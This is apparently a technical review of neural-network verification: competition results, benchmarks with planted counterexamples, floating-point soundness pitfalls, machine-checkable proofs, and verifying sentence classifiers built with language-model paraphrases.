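| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
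| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |

The penalty for wrong answers can outweigh a tool's correct answers on a benchmark. NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers correctly, but its 86 wrong or unsupported answers reduced its score there to 0. Vibecheck, whose developers had an AI model write the code, gave no wrong or unsupported answers.

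NeuralSAT was the highest-placed tool built like an SMT solver in 2026. It came second in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Marabou did not enter in either year. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools again combined branch and bound with bound propagation on a graphics processor.

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) reports that a recent version of Marabou left 40 of 163 ACAS Xu queries unsolved with four processor cores and 20 minutes per query. An addition to the solver reduced this to 15. For a rough comparison, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries in the competition with a limit of 116 seconds, though they had much more powerful hardware.

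The organisers test every reported violation by running the network, but they accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, for instance, a tool called ACT got full marks for declaring all 200 properties proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The builders of that benchmark had removed almost every query with a known violation, so a false claim would probably have gone unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

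### A verifier without branch and bound

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs PGD, then propagates linear bounds of the kind α,β-CROWN uses. If neither settles the query, it returns "unknown" rather than splitting the query into smaller cases.

SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN and slightly more than NeuralSAT. It proved only 544 properties, 27% as many as the winner. A short program that mostly reuses existing software can therefore come close to the best tools at finding counterexamples, but proofs depend heavily on branch and bound, which it lacks.

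The totals somewhat exaggerate the difference, because SuperSimple gave correct answers on only 16 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 16, α,β-CROWN found 1,087 violations and proved 1,607 properties, and SuperSimple found 93% as many violations and 34% as many proofs. One of the 16, the sentence-classifier benchmark safeNLP, supplied 662 of the violations, and both tools found all of them. Without safeNLP, SuperSimple's figures fall to 81% of the violations and 32% of the proofs.

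Individual benchmarks show where the two tools differ:

| Benchmark | Violations: α,β-CROWN | Violations: SuperSimple | Proofs: α,β-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 47 | 38 | 139 | 54 |
| MalBeWare, malware classifiers | 29 | 29 | 121 | 120 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 | 418 | 161 |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 33 | 33 | 127 | 0 |
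| TinyImageNet, image classifiers | 38 | 35 | 139 | 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training, image classifiers | 11 | 11 | 27 | 0 |
| ReluSplitter, rewritten networks | 24 | 24 | 96 | 28 |
| ml4acopf, power grids | 6 | 0 | 62 | 17 |
| SAT ReLU, encoded logic formulas | 50 | 34 | 50 | 31 |
| SoundnessBench, planted counterexamples | 45 | 0 | 14 | 11 |

The simple tool usually matched the winner at finding violations but proved far fewer properties, as on CIFAR-100. The malware classifiers are an exception because almost all of their properties could be proved without splitting.

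Some of the zeros in the proof column are due to how the benchmark builders chose the queries. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that a basic form of bound propagation could verify, and they filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way. SuperSimple uses almost the same method, so it had little chance of proving anything about the remaining images. These benchmarks test difficult proofs, and SuperSimple would have done better on a random selection of images.

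The ReluSplitter benchmark gives a cleaner comparison. It mixes original networks with rewritten versions that compute exactly the same function but have more ReLUs that can take either state within the region. The rewriting makes the proofs harder but does not change the counterexamples. SuperSimple found all 24 violations but proved only 28 of the 96 properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

### The violations that the simple attack missed

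SuperSimple found 175 fewer violations than α,β-CROWN. Of that difference, 95 came from benchmarks where SuperSimple gave no correct answers, perhaps because it could not handle the networks. Another 45 came from SoundnessBench, whose builders hid counterexamples from gradient attacks, and 16 came from SAT ReLU, which is also synthetic. The remaining 19 came from the other 14 shared benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN found 992 violations.

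Nine of the 19 were on ACAS Xu. Six were on ml4acopf, where networks predict how to run a power grid and the properties limit how far a prediction can break physical and operating constraints. The benchmark's builders had adjusted the regions and limits until their own simple PGD attack found no violations, so the six that remained were ones such an attack tends to miss. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each found six.

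Each network in the SAT ReLU benchmark encodes a random 3-SAT formula, much as the NP-completeness proof does, so every input in a violation must be 0 or 1. A gradient search moves through the values in between, where a small step towards satisfying one clause can break another. All 14 of SuperSimple's wrong or unsupported answers were also on this benchmark.

SobolBox did better on SAT ReLU, finding 49 of the 50 violations. It treats the network as a black box, running inputs through it and looking only at the outputs. It starts with sample points that cover the region evenly, then uses general-purpose optimisers to improve the most promising ones. For problems with binary inputs, it has a separate mode that rounds the samples to 0 or 1. This mode probably explains the SAT ReLU result, in which case knowing that the inputs were binary helped more than having the gradient.

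SobolBox also did well on ACAS Xu, where it found 42 violations, compared with 38 for SuperSimple and 47 for the best tools. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a few thousand points cover a region fairly densely. On the ten benchmarks it entered other than safeNLP, SobolBox found 152 violations and α,β-CROWN found 165. On safeNLP, SobolBox found only 203 of the 662 violations, perhaps because each query had a 20-second limit.

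SobolBox reported 204 properties as "proved", but its method is unsound, as its developer acknowledges. It estimates a network's range of outputs from the inputs it has tried and reports that the property holds if this range contains no violation, but the true range may be wider. The competition still awarded points for these answers when no other tool had a counterexample. SobolBox was right about most of the ACAS Xu properties it declared safe, which shows that a good search can often guess correctly that a property holds, though not that it can replace a proof.

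### How large the proofs can be

Progress since Reluplex is clearest on ACAS Xu. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved most of the properties in under three seconds each. It also found a violation of property 7 in 0.37 seconds, where Reluplex had timed out, and a violation of property 8 in 0.32 seconds, where Reluplex had taken 11 hours.

The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the regular track was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. This is a smaller step up from ACAS Xu than one would expect from the parameter counts. Some of the properties let only a single pixel change, although others cover changes to all 150,528 input numbers. When few inputs can change, most ReLUs deep in the network keep the same state and need no split. The tools also had a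 generous time limit, averaging 20 minutes per query.

Deshmukh and colleagues worked on a similar scale, testing a network of 105.8 million parameters that assigns aircraft parts to flights and storage racks. They wanted to see whether its decisions would hold under small changes to the problem. The tool proved robustness on four of ten problems and found violations on the other six, taking 2.6 seconds on average. Ten problems are too few to estimate how often the method would succeed on others.

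Verification can still time out on much smaller networks. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses six convolutional image classifiers trained with a method meant to make robustness easier to prove. α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, or about 5%, and those timeouts alone add up to 35 days of computing. One of the wider networks accounted for 1,433 of the timeouts, over 14% of its queries, while two others had fewer than 140 each.

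The benchmark contains 60 of these queries, and the selection deliberately favours hard ones. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, proving 27 properties and finding 11 violations. SuperSimple also found 11 violations but proved no properties.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof is possible.

### What a language model would have to beat

In tests by Davis and Wu, a gradient search (PGD) found every known violation before branch and bound began. They ran α,β-CROWN on 800 image-classifier queries, 200 from each of four benchmarks. The tool found 307 violations, all with PGD. The search took an average of 0.1 seconds or less on three benchmarks and 2.4 seconds on the fourth. Another 88 queries timed out, between 9 and 35 on each benchmark, and some of those may contain undiscovered violations.

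In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN spent about a third of a second on a typical ACAS Xu violation, or roughly 15 seconds for all 47. A language model would need a comparable time just to write out a few candidates of five numbers each. For images, a single candidate is thousands of numbers, and the change that fools the classifier is often too small to see, so a description such as "a car in fog" would not specify it.

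A language model could be more useful where the gradient gives little guidance. One competition benchmark contains traffic-sign classifiers that use the sign function, which outputs only -1 or 1. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD has no direction to follow. The tools' results differed far more than usual on this benchmark. α,β-CROWN found 36 violations among the 45 queries, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one, while no tool proved any property. On SAT ReLU, too, knowledge of the problem's structure seems to have made up for the lack of a helpful gradient. A language model might recognise such structure from a description of the network. Nobody in the competition tested this, and a programmer can also write a special search mode by hand, as SobolBox's developer did.

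One attack occasionally finds a violation that another misses. On the certified-training benchmark, Vibecheck took 4.2 seconds to find a violation that α,β-CROWN never found. A language model could help in such cases by suggesting different starting points for PGD, but its suggestions would have to work better than additional random starting points.

Better proposals could solve only a limited number of additional queries. α,β-CROWN left 209 of the 3,373 regular-track queries without a correct answer, and even a perfect proposer could settle only those that have a violation. The largest group is 77 queries about vision transformers. The builders of that benchmark had already attacked each image with PGD from 1,000 starting points and discarded the images where the attack succeeded. Another 40 queries are on CIFAR-100, 28 on small image classifiers with short time limits, 23 on TinyImageNet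 and 22 on the certified-training benchmark. Some of these queries may well have violations, but the competition's results cannot show how many.

A better proposer could not have helped with the 1,982 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, because they had no counterexamples. Davis and Wu's addition to the solvers targets the proof itself. Before the search begins, the solver takes each undecided ReLU and assumes first that it is active, then that it is inactive. Each time, it propagates the bounds and records which other ReLUs are forced into one state. The solver can then reject any later branch that contradicts these implications, and it can use them to shorten the clauses it learns from failed branches.

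On the 800 image queries, this change raised the number of proofs from 405 to 414 and left the number of violations found at 307. The gain was larger in Marabou, where proofs on ACAS Xu rose from 99 to 124 and violations stayed at 24. On safeNLP, Marabou proved 24 more properties but found 21 fewer violations, because the change altered the order in which it explored the parts of each region. An attack run before the search might have found those violations anyway, as SuperSimple's did on the competition's version of the same benchmark.

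## Planted counterexamples that gradient attacks miss

The competition's organisers accept a proof unless another tool refutes it, so a faulty verifier can go unnoticed on queries where every tool's attack fails. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every property of a vision transformer benchmark as proved, and no other tool found a violation. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

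Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) provide a set of queries with known answers in *SoundnessBench*. They trained networks to give a wrong answer at chosen inputs and to resist gradient attacks everywhere else, so any verifier that declares such a network safe is wrong. The networks could also test new proposers, because they contain violations that the usual attacks cannot find.

### Two training aims

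Each network sorts lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers into two classes. For every network, the researchers drew 20 random points and gave each a random label. Around each point they placed a box in which every number can change by up to ε, either 0.2 or 0.5. The property to verify is that the network gives every input in the box the central point's label. In 10 of the 20 boxes, they picked an input to become a counterexample. They made this input by moving each of the central point's numbers up or down by at least 98% of ε, which puts it close to a corner of the box.

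The first training aim is to make the network mislabel the chosen input. The penalty for failing to do so is

max(0, score of correct label - score of wrong label + 0.01)

which falls to zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01. A standard penalty would keep widening the lead, and Zhou and colleagues found that a wide lead makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find. On four set-ups, they got an average of 5.8 to 10 hidden counterexamples out of 10 with this penalty, and at most 1.2 without it.

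The second aim is to label everything else in the box correctly. In each round of training, PGD looks for an input that the network mislabels, and the network trains on it. The two aims conflict, and training on the newest input often undid the effect of earlier ones. The researchers therefore kept the inputs from the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them. When they kept only the last 10, no counterexample stayed hidden.

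All 260 planted inputs became real violations. To find out which were hidden, the researchers ran PGD from 1,000 starting points, with 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They discarded the 54 boxes where an attack succeeded and kept the other 206. The set has 26 networks, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and small vision transformers. One of them has no hidden counterexample left.

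The researchers also measured how far the planted inputs lie from the nearest correctly labelled input. The average distance was 0.00026 in one network, whose boxes are 1 wide in each direction, and 0.00073 in another, whose boxes are 0.4 wide. A search can therefore pass very close to a violation without finding it.

### False proofs from three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on these networks with a limit of 100 seconds per query. The percentages they report correspond to the following numbers of false proofs among the 206 queries:

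| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 | None |

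α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a small window over its input and outputs the average of the values in each position. The library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. The planted counterexamples led its developers to the bug, which they have fixed. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

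The competition usually detects errors by comparing tools with each other, but two verifiers that use the shared library can agree on a wrong answer.

A zero in the table is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because a verifier that times out makes no false claims. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou proved nothing on the average-pooling networks, even in the boxes without a planted counterexample, and neither could run the vision transformers.

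The researchers also deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large an error had to be before the benchmark detected it. In one test, the tools skipped a random share of the new cases at every split. The first false proof appeared only when this share reached 38 to 45%, depending on the network, so a verifier could skip a third of its cases at every split on these networks and still pass. In another test, the tools made the input region and internal bounds too narrow, and the first false proof appeared when these had shrunk by 26 to 50%.

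The solver and proposer can thus check each other, since the solver can refute a proposer's claim about a region and one violating input from the proposer is enough to show that a solver's proof is wrong. That input can also help in debugging the solver. Zhou and colleagues mention a tool, DelBugV, that shrinks a network to a small version that still triggers the solver's bug.

Some verifier bugs can be found without a property violation. Suppose a faulty verifier calculates that ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 0.8 for x in [-1, 1]. Running the network on x = 0.9 gives 0.9, so the bound is wrong. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, compares sample runs with its own bounds in this way. Random inputs are often enough to find such errors. A more selective proposer would help only where the bounds are slightly wrong, or wrong only in a small part of the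 region.

### The benchmark in the 2026 competition

The α,β-CROWN team, which shares members with the group that built SoundnessBench, proposed a version of it for the 2026 competition. It has two ReLU networks and 60 queries, some of them with planted counterexamples. Seven tools scored at least one correct answer:

| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
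| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| N2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |

By then, the best tools could find most of the counterexamples. SuperSimple's plain PGD found none of them, so α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck probably used stronger searches. α,β-CROWN typically took 20 to 30 seconds to find a violation and less than a second to prove a property, whereas on ACAS Xu it found violations faster than it proved properties. Knowing how the benchmark worked may have helped α,β-CROWN's developers, but Vibecheck, from a different team, still found 39 counterexamples.

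α,β-CROWN answered six more queries correctly than Vibecheck but came second on this benchmark because of its one penalty. The penalty was probably for an invalid counterexample. For a false proof, the organisers would have needed a valid counterexample from another tool, and they list no confirmed answer for that query. NeuralSAT's penalties are harder to interpret. At least six of the eight were on queries where α,β-CROWN found a valid counterexample, so NeuralSAT either declared a false property proved or returned a counterexample that failed the check. The published results count both kinds of error together.

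The SAT ReLU benchmark requires no training and is built from 50 logic formulas with a solution and 50 without one, so the correct answer to all 100 queries is known. SoundnessBench guarantees an answer only where it has a planted counterexample, and in other boxes the property may or may not hold. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using such known answers in future scoring.

### Whether a language model could find them

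Zhou and colleagues tested only two attacks, PGD and AutoAttack. Neither they nor Ladner and colleagues report testing whether a language model could propose counterexamples for these networks.

A proposer that works differently from PGD would be most useful on queries like these, because if one verifier's gradient attack misses a violation, the others are likely to miss it too.

But a language model has little to reason about here. The central point of each box and the planted input are both lists of random numbers with random labels, so knowledge of the world doesn't help the model choose which of the 25 numbers to raise and which to lower. A planted reaction to something meaningful, such as a particular phrase in a message, would be a fairer test.

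A language model that had read how Zhou and colleagues built the original benchmark could still narrow the search. Every planted input lies near a corner of its box, with each number in the outermost 1% of its range at one end or the other. For a network with 10 inputs, the box has only 1,024 corners. A solver could search a tiny box at each corner, where most ReLUs would probably have only one possible state, making the search fast. This might uncover the 31 hidden counterexamples in the networks with 10 inputs. The number of corners rises to 33.6 million with 25 inputs and about 4 × 10^22 with 75.

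A programmer could write this search in a few lines, though, and it would not help with networks whose violations lie elsewhere. A new proposer could also add little on the 2026 version, because α,β-CROWN alone settled 59 of the 60 queries. It could save time on the violations only by finding them in under 20 seconds.

### When rounding changes the answer

Running the network on a proposed input is the simplest check, but the result can depend on the computer because networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. Most verifiers instead model the network with real numbers.

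Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the problem with a short sum. Double precision, a common number format, cannot store 2^53 + 1 exactly. With the rounding mode in their example, the result depends on the order of the operations:

(2^53 + 1) - 2^53 = 0

(2^53 - 2^53) + 1 = 1

The number format also affects the result. For example, 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which has fewer digits. When hardware adds many numbers in parallel, the order of the additions can change from one run to the next.

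An attacker can exploit this by building a switch into a network. In real arithmetic, the sum above is always 1, so a verifier checks only how the network behaves when the sum is 1. On a machine that computes the sum as 0, later layers can behave differently, for example by swapping the two classes. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic in this way, and none of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded the outputs of the deployed networks. A verifier with exact arithmetic would not solve the problem, because it would still analyse the ideal network instead of the deployed one.

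Such errors can occur without malicious design. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already presented an efficient search for adversarial images that contradict a complete verifier's answer. It recommends modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network, or using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. However, Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations can vary.

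These problems affect a proof more than a proposed input. If someone runs an input on the deployed system and gets a wrong output, the failure is real on that system, even if exact arithmetic would give a different result. The failure may not recur on another machine, or even on the next run.

### The 2026 rules for counterexamples

A competition needs a fixed rule for such cases. In earlier years, the organisers allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so contradictory answers could both count as correct.

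The absolute-value network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) has a maximum output of 1 on [-1, 1], so the property that f(x) stays below 1.00005 on that interval is true. But if the rules allow an input to exceed its limits by 0.0001, the input 1.0001 is also allowed, and its output of 1.0001 violates the property. One tool could then prove the property and another could refute it, and both would earn full points.

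Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter check for 2026. The input must now lie within the exact limits, so they would reject 1.0001. They then run the network in a fixed version of the same software on an ordinary processor, and sort the result into one of three classes:

| Result of the check | Points | Refutes another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Input within the limits, output a violation | 10 | Yes |
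| Input within the limits, output within 0.0001 of a violation | 10 | No |
| Anything else | -150 | No |

In the example, the input 1 gives an output of 1, which is 0.00005 short of a violation. A tool that returned this input would still receive 10 points, as would a tool that proved the property, but the near miss no longer counts as evidence that the property is false. The middle class exists because a tool may correctly calculate a genuine violation that the organisers' software then rounds to the other side of the limit.

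The organisers acknowledge that their reference run is a floating-point computation, so an input extremely close to the limit could still change class with a different version of the software. The planted counterexamples should mostly be safe from this, because training aims to give the wrong label a lead of 0.01, which is 100 times the tolerance. If a language model rounds an input number to a few decimals, the result can fall just outside the allowed region, so a program should move every number back within its limits before the check.

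### Proofs that a separate program can check

Planted counterexamples can test any verifier, but they only sample its behavior. A machine-checkable proof lets an outsider check a particular UNSAT answer. The verifier records its case splits as a tree and attaches a short calculation to the end of each branch. A separate program then repeats the calculations.

The query whether f(x) can reach 1.2 on [-1, 1] needs one split. In the branch where x is positive, the first ReLU passes on its input and the second outputs 0. With a and b as the two outputs, the equations are

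y - a - b = 0

a - x = 0

b = 0

The verifier only has to record what to multiply each equation by before adding them. Here all three multipliers are 1, and the sum is y - x = 0, which is impossible because the limits make y - x at least 0.2. The same method rules out the other branch.

The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Finding them can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), which introduced such proofs for Marabou, notes that the checker needs no division, which makes it less sensitive to rounding. If a rounding error leads Marabou to a wrong UNSAT answer, the check fails at some branch and the user receives a warning.

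The same work explains why these proofs can be much longer than a counterexample. If every UNSAT answer had a proof of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most researchers expect that the two classes differ, but no one has proved it.

Proof size is therefore the main drawback. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, verifiers typically store many intermediate results, whether or not the final proof needs them. Its best method for removing unneeded results made proofs 37 to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88%. Producing a proof can also slow the original search. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* notes that some of a verifier's optimisations have no matching proof steps, so the verifier has to switch them off. It proposes shorter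 proofs based on a simplified version of the network, though this is still work in progress.

The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and written in C++, which raised doubts about its rounding and correctness. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker's developers proved it correct, including the version of the Farkas lemma it relies on. This reliability makes checking slower, so an earlier version, in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), lets users choose faster data structures without a correctness proof or accept parts of a proof unchecked.

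Few verifiers produce such proofs so far, though Marabou and PICID do for networks about the size of those in ACAS Xu. A proof that passes every check still covers only the equations given to the checker. If the verifier translates a layer incorrectly and passes the resulting equations to the checker, the proof can be valid for the wrong network. Even if the equations are right, the proof describes the network in real arithmetic, so it cannot rule out the hidden switches that Szász and colleagues built.

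## Paraphrases from a language model, checked as regions

Sentences suit a language model better than planted counterexamples made of random numbers, because it can word the same question in many ways. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, used a language model and some simpler programs to reword sentences. They turned the results into vectors, drew a box around them and used Marabou to check whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. This appears to be the closest published case to pairing a language model with an SMT-based network verifier, although the language model helps define the region and does not propose a violation.

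The classifier is meant to filter questions before they reach a chatbot. Ladner and colleagues note that EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. Users can phrase this question in many ways. The filter would recognise it and pass it to a simple rule-based program with a fixed answer. A second filter would catch medical questions so that the chatbot does not give harmful advice.

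For the first filter, the researchers used the R-U-A-Robot dataset of 6,800 sentences. Half of them ask whether the speaker is talking to a machine, counting 680 ambiguous sentences that the researchers included in this half to be safe. The second dataset has 1,417 medical questions from Reddit and 1,500 other sentences.

Casadio and colleagues first tried Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot with 13 billion parameters, as the filter itself. It caught only 58% of the robot questions and 70% of the medical ones, though about 40% of its answers were missing because of technical errors. At least five of its answers said it was human. A small classifier trained for the task caught 91% and 93%.

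### From one question to one query

The first step is to produce variants of each sentence that should get the same label. Simple rules add typing errors or change words. For example, "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", a sentence in the robot dataset, becomes "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?" when a word is dropped and "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?" when the tense is changed. For freer rewordings, the researchers used either Polyjuice, a rewriting program based on GPT-2, or Vicuna, which they asked to rephrase each sentence. In the Vicuna experiments, a sentence has up to 16 variants: five with typing errors, six with changed words and five from Vicuna.

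The second step uses Sentence-BERT, a transformer trained to give similar sentences nearby vectors, to turn each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then reduces these to 30, keeping the directions in which the sentences differ most. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) describes the software that carries out these steps and writes the resulting queries in the competition's file format.

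The third step draws the box. For each of the 30 numbers, the lower limit is the smallest value among the sentence and its variants, and the upper limit is the largest. Suppose for illustration that the vectors had only two numbers, and that three sentences landed at these points:

| Sentence | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Can u tell me if you are a chatbot? | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Can u tell if you are a chatbot? | 0.3 | 0.6 |
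| Can u tell me if you were a chatbot? | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The box would then run from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first direction and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the second. It would include the corner (0.2, 0.1), which is far from all three sentences.

A tighter shape would leave out such corners. The tightest convex shape is the convex hull, which in two dimensions is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. The number of steps needed to compute it grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. For 17 sentences in 30 dimensions, this is 17^15, or about 3 × 10^18 steps. The researchers instead rotate the data before drawing the boxes. An upright box around sentences that lie along a diagonal is mostly empty, but if the data is rotated so that the diagonal lines up with an axis, a long, thin box can enclose them.

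The classifier takes the 30 numbers, passes them through 128 ReLUs and outputs two scores, one for "asks about identity" and one for "something else". The last step is to query Marabou, which searches the box for a vector whose second score is at least as high as its first. If Marabou returns UNSAT, the classifier labels every vector in the box "asks about identity".

### How many boxes the verifiers proved

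Casadio and colleagues compared boxes drawn around variants with cubes of a fixed size around each original sentence. They used Marabou and a faster, incomplete tool, ERAN, which relies on bound propagation. For a classifier with ordinary training, the verifiers proved these percentages of the boxes:

| Region around each sentence | Robot: ERAN | Robot: Marabou | Medical: ERAN | Medical: Marabou |
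|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, each number ±0.005 | 88.7 | not reported | 97.9 | not reported |
| Cube, each number ±0.05 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 38.0 |
| Box around all typing errors | 0.9 | 4.9 | 39.7 | 64.0 |
| Box around repeated letters only | 1.7 | 9.5 | 48.7 | 66.8 |
| Box around word changes | 1.8 | 11.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Box around Polyjuice rewordings | not tested | not tested | 50.1 | 61.6 |

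Marabou proved 66.8% of the boxes around repeated letters, and ERAN proved 48.7%. For the boxes around Polyjuice rewordings, Marabou proved 61.6% and ERAN 50.1%. The advantage of case splits is therefore 18.1 percentage points on the first kind of box and 11.5 on the second. The researchers summarise the comparison as up to 66.8% for Marabou against at most 50.1% for ERAN, which combines figures from different kinds of box.

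The shape of a region matters as well as its size. The boxes around typing errors and the cubes of ±0.05 have similar average volumes, but on the medical data both verifiers proved far more of the boxes than of the cubes. A box that follows the variants is narrow in directions where rewording changes little, so it is less likely to cross into the other class.

The robot questions are much harder because many sentences in the other class closely resemble them. For example, "Are you a liar" differs from "Are you a robot?" by a single word, so a box around variants of one can easily include the other.

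The tiny cubes of ±0.005 have the highest rates, but they are nearly useless because a proof about one covers the original sentence and hardly any other. The researchers generated 144,500 variants of the robot questions, and only 2,821 (2%) fell inside any of the 3,400 cubes. On the medical data, 10 out of 11,209 did.

The boxes around word changes contained 48% of the robot variants. But this figure includes boxes that no verifier proved, and Marabou proved fewer than one in eight of the boxes for this classifier.

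### Training the classifier on its own boxes

Adding the variants to the training data does not help much. On the medical data, the share of Polyjuice boxes that Marabou proved fell from 61.6% to 38.2% after the researchers added the Polyjuice rewordings. On the robot data, adding typing errors slightly raised the share of matching boxes proved, from 4.9% to 8.5%. A proof requires the right label throughout the box, so it is not enough that the extra sentences correct the classifier at a few more points.

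In robust training, the classifier trains on errors that PGD finds anywhere in the box, as the networks in SoundnessBench do. The boxes are wide in some directions and narrow in others, so PGD used a different step size for each direction. Marabou could then verify 82.2% of the Polyjuice boxes on the medical data and 45.1% of the word-change boxes on the robot data, up from 61.6% and 11.7%. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences dropped by about one percentage point.

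The evidence is mixed on whether the rewordings mattered or any region of about the right size would have worked as well. On the medical boxes around typing errors, a classifier trained on plain cubes of ±0.05 did almost as well as the one trained on Polyjuice boxes, with 79.3% proved against 81.9%. On the Polyjuice boxes themselves, Marabou proved only 66.2% for the cube-trained classifier, which suggests that the rewordings did matter there. With ERAN, however, the cube-trained classifier did slightly better than the other, with 59.8% against 57.4%.

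The researchers also ran other verifiers on the Polyjuice-trained classifier. α,β-CROWN proved 88.4% of the Polyjuice boxes and Marabou proved 82.2%, although the researchers say elsewhere in the paper that Marabou proves more. Both tools are complete, so with unlimited time they should agree on every box. The gap of about 60 boxes probably comes from timeouts.

For the experiments with Vicuna, each box encloses the typing errors, word changes and Vicuna rewordings together. No result isolates Vicuna's share. Marabou proved these percentages of the boxes:

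| Classifier | Robot | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.6 | 58.7 |
| Robust training | 15.9 | 70.6 |
| Robust training, after removing dissimilar variants | 21.9 | 73.5 |

Robust training had a larger drawback here. On the robot data, it raised the share of identity questions the classifier caught from 91% to 99%, but lowered the share of alarms that were correct from 96% to 85%. With a larger embedding model of 2.7 billion parameters, that share fell from 97% to 60%. Training a classifier to give everything in a box the same label also makes it mislabel any inputs there that belong to the other class. This may be acceptable for a filter that errs on the side of caution, since a false alarm only makes the chatbot mention that it is a machine when nobody asked.

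### The safeNLP benchmark

The same team turned this method into safeNLP, the first language benchmark in the verification competition. It has two robustly trained classifiers, one for each dataset, each with 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLUs and two outputs. The 1,080 queries are randomly selected boxes around typing errors, word changes and Vicuna rewordings. Each query has a 20-second limit, for a total of six hours.

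Ladner and colleagues report that two tools settled every query in 2026:

| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 33 |
| Bright | 278 | 659 | 143 |
| NNV | 254 | 645 | 181 |
| CORA | 258 | 639 | 183 |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 257 |

Even SuperSimple's plain PGD found the violations easily. The tool Agate lost points on 661 queries because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out, so it had probably found nearly all the violations too.

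Therefore, if a violation on safeNLP is any vector of 30 numbers that gets the wrong label, a language model has none left to discover. It is harder to find a violation that corresponds to a sentence.

### Vectors that match no sentence

Every grid of pixel values is an image, even if it looks like noise. By contrast, Sentence-BERT assigns a vector to every sentence, but most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can run the model backwards to find out which ones do. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They also use the term for a related problem, in which the model places sentences with different meanings close together.

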